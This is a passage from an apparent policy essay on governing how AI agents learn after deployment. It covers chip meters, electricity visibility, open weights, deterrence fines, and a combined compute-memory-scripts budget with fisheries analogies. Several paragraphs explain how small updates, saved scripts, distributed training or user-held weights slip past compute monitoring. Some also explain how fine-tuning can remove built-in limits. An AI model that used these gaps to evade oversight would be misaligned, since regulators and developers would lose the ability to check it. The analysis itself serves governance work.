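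Chip-level monitoring is the most promising method but also the least developed. A meter on each chip would count its operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use these records to prove that it had not carried out a forbidden run, by accounting for every job in its data centres and showing that the jobs add up to the chips' full capacity. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

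Even a working meter would be of little use for small updates. A thousand H100s at half speed perform about 6 × 10²³ operations a week. If the accounts balanced to within 1 per cent, the gap would be

0.01 × 6 × 10²³ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is enough for 10,000 Sunday updates, or 500 runs like the one that trained 13 parameters. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their proposals to thousands of chips running for months, so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller users. Even the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft agreement is about 17,000 times the size of the Sunday update.

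Large training runs are visible because they use so much electricity and equipment. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, and frontier runs today need whole data centres, with power lines, cooling and chip orders that outsiders can trace. The Sunday update uses about as much electricity as boiling a litre of water. Saving a script uses practically none, and on a chip meter it looks like any other reply to a customer. Large runs may also become harder to spot, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that a regulator who finds one of these computers may be unable to prove that it is part of a larger run.

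### When users hold the weights

These checks depend on an operator running the agent and keeping its records. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it, copy it and attach any memory to it without telling the developer, who can't recall the model afterwards. Users can strip out or forge the information that shows where a model came from. Further training can also remove a limit on learning that the developer built into the model.

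Controls outside the model last longer. A cloud company can still limit what customers run on its machines, and a website that hosts models can refuse to distribute some of them. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing deployed models and finds that 15 are supported by commercial technology. But Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative operator and users of low to medium skill, and none of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. When people run models on their own computers, a cap depends on little more than a licence term.

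### Whether a leaky cap is worth having

Defenders of caps can reply that most laws are useful even though they are imperfectly enforced. Ansari argues that hardware controls needn't be unbreakable, as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and cheating by states leaves evidence. Many firms would obey a clear rule without much checking, since they have customers, insurers and staff who might reveal a violation.

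Making cheating more expensive is hard when an update costs 40 cents, so deterrence has to come from the penalty. If an operator saves $200,000 a year in testing by hiding its updates, and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing, the fine has to exceed $4 million. A legislature can set such a fine, and large companies would take it seriously, but a small firm that couldn't pay it might not.

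Some evidence also suggests that a cap slows people down even when they find ways around it. Kompas and colleagues found that technical efficiency fell while Australian prawn crews were shifting to unregulated inputs. By analogy, an AI agent may work less well if it has to keep in notes what it could have learned in its weights. That would help anyone who wants to slow capability growth, but the burden would fall almost entirely on honest operators.

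The reply is weakest against ordinary progress, because even a fully cooperative company will keep improving its methods. Honest firms will report what their updates achieve, which makes a cap easier to revise, but someone still has to measure those gains and lower the cap.

### One budget for several channels

A regulator can close some of the gaps between separate caps by adding them together. Suppose a company has to test its agent when

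C / C_max + M / M_max + S / S_max > 1

where C is the training compute since the last test, M is the size of the new shared lessons in memory, and S is the number of new scripts and tools. Take limits of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100 kilobytes and five scripts. After ten Sundays, the travel company has used half of the compute allowance. If the agent has also saved 30 kilobytes of lessons and two scripts, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2 and a test is due, although the company is well within every separate limit. Moving learning from the weights to the notes no longer gets it a fresh allowance. The compute behind an imported add-on could go into the same sum.

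This formula sets an exchange rate by treating five scripts as equal to 20 weeks of training, and nobody knows whether that rate is right. One script was enough to solve the Game of 24. Changes can also reinforce each other, as when training teaches an agent to use its notes better, and a simple sum doesn't count that. Pistillo and Villalobos's fixes are early attempts at exchange rates, for instance between inference and training, but they don't cover memory or tools.

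Kennedy's work in Iceland shows what a measured exchange rate looks like. He fitted an index of fishing pressure to 40 years of records. With nets at their recent average, it comes to about

index = 0.03 + 0.0020 × boats + 0.0073 × days

and the target is 0.75 or less. With 150 boats fishing for 30 days, the index is about 0.55. Doubling the days raises it to about 0.77, and doubling the boats to about 0.85. Iceland had mainly been adjusting the days, although the number of boats mattered more. The full version, which includes nets and two other terms, put the index on the correct side of the target in three years out of four.

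That is respectable, but it took four decades of data on one fish and one kind of net. One of the extra terms accounts for a change in 2005, when Iceland first limited each boat's fishing days. From then on, the same effort produced more fishing pressure than before, by an amount equal to almost a quarter of the target. Kennedy doesn't know why. A similar shift could happen with AI, so a regulator who fitted a budget to updates made before any rule existed would have to measure the exchange rates again once companies were working under the budget.
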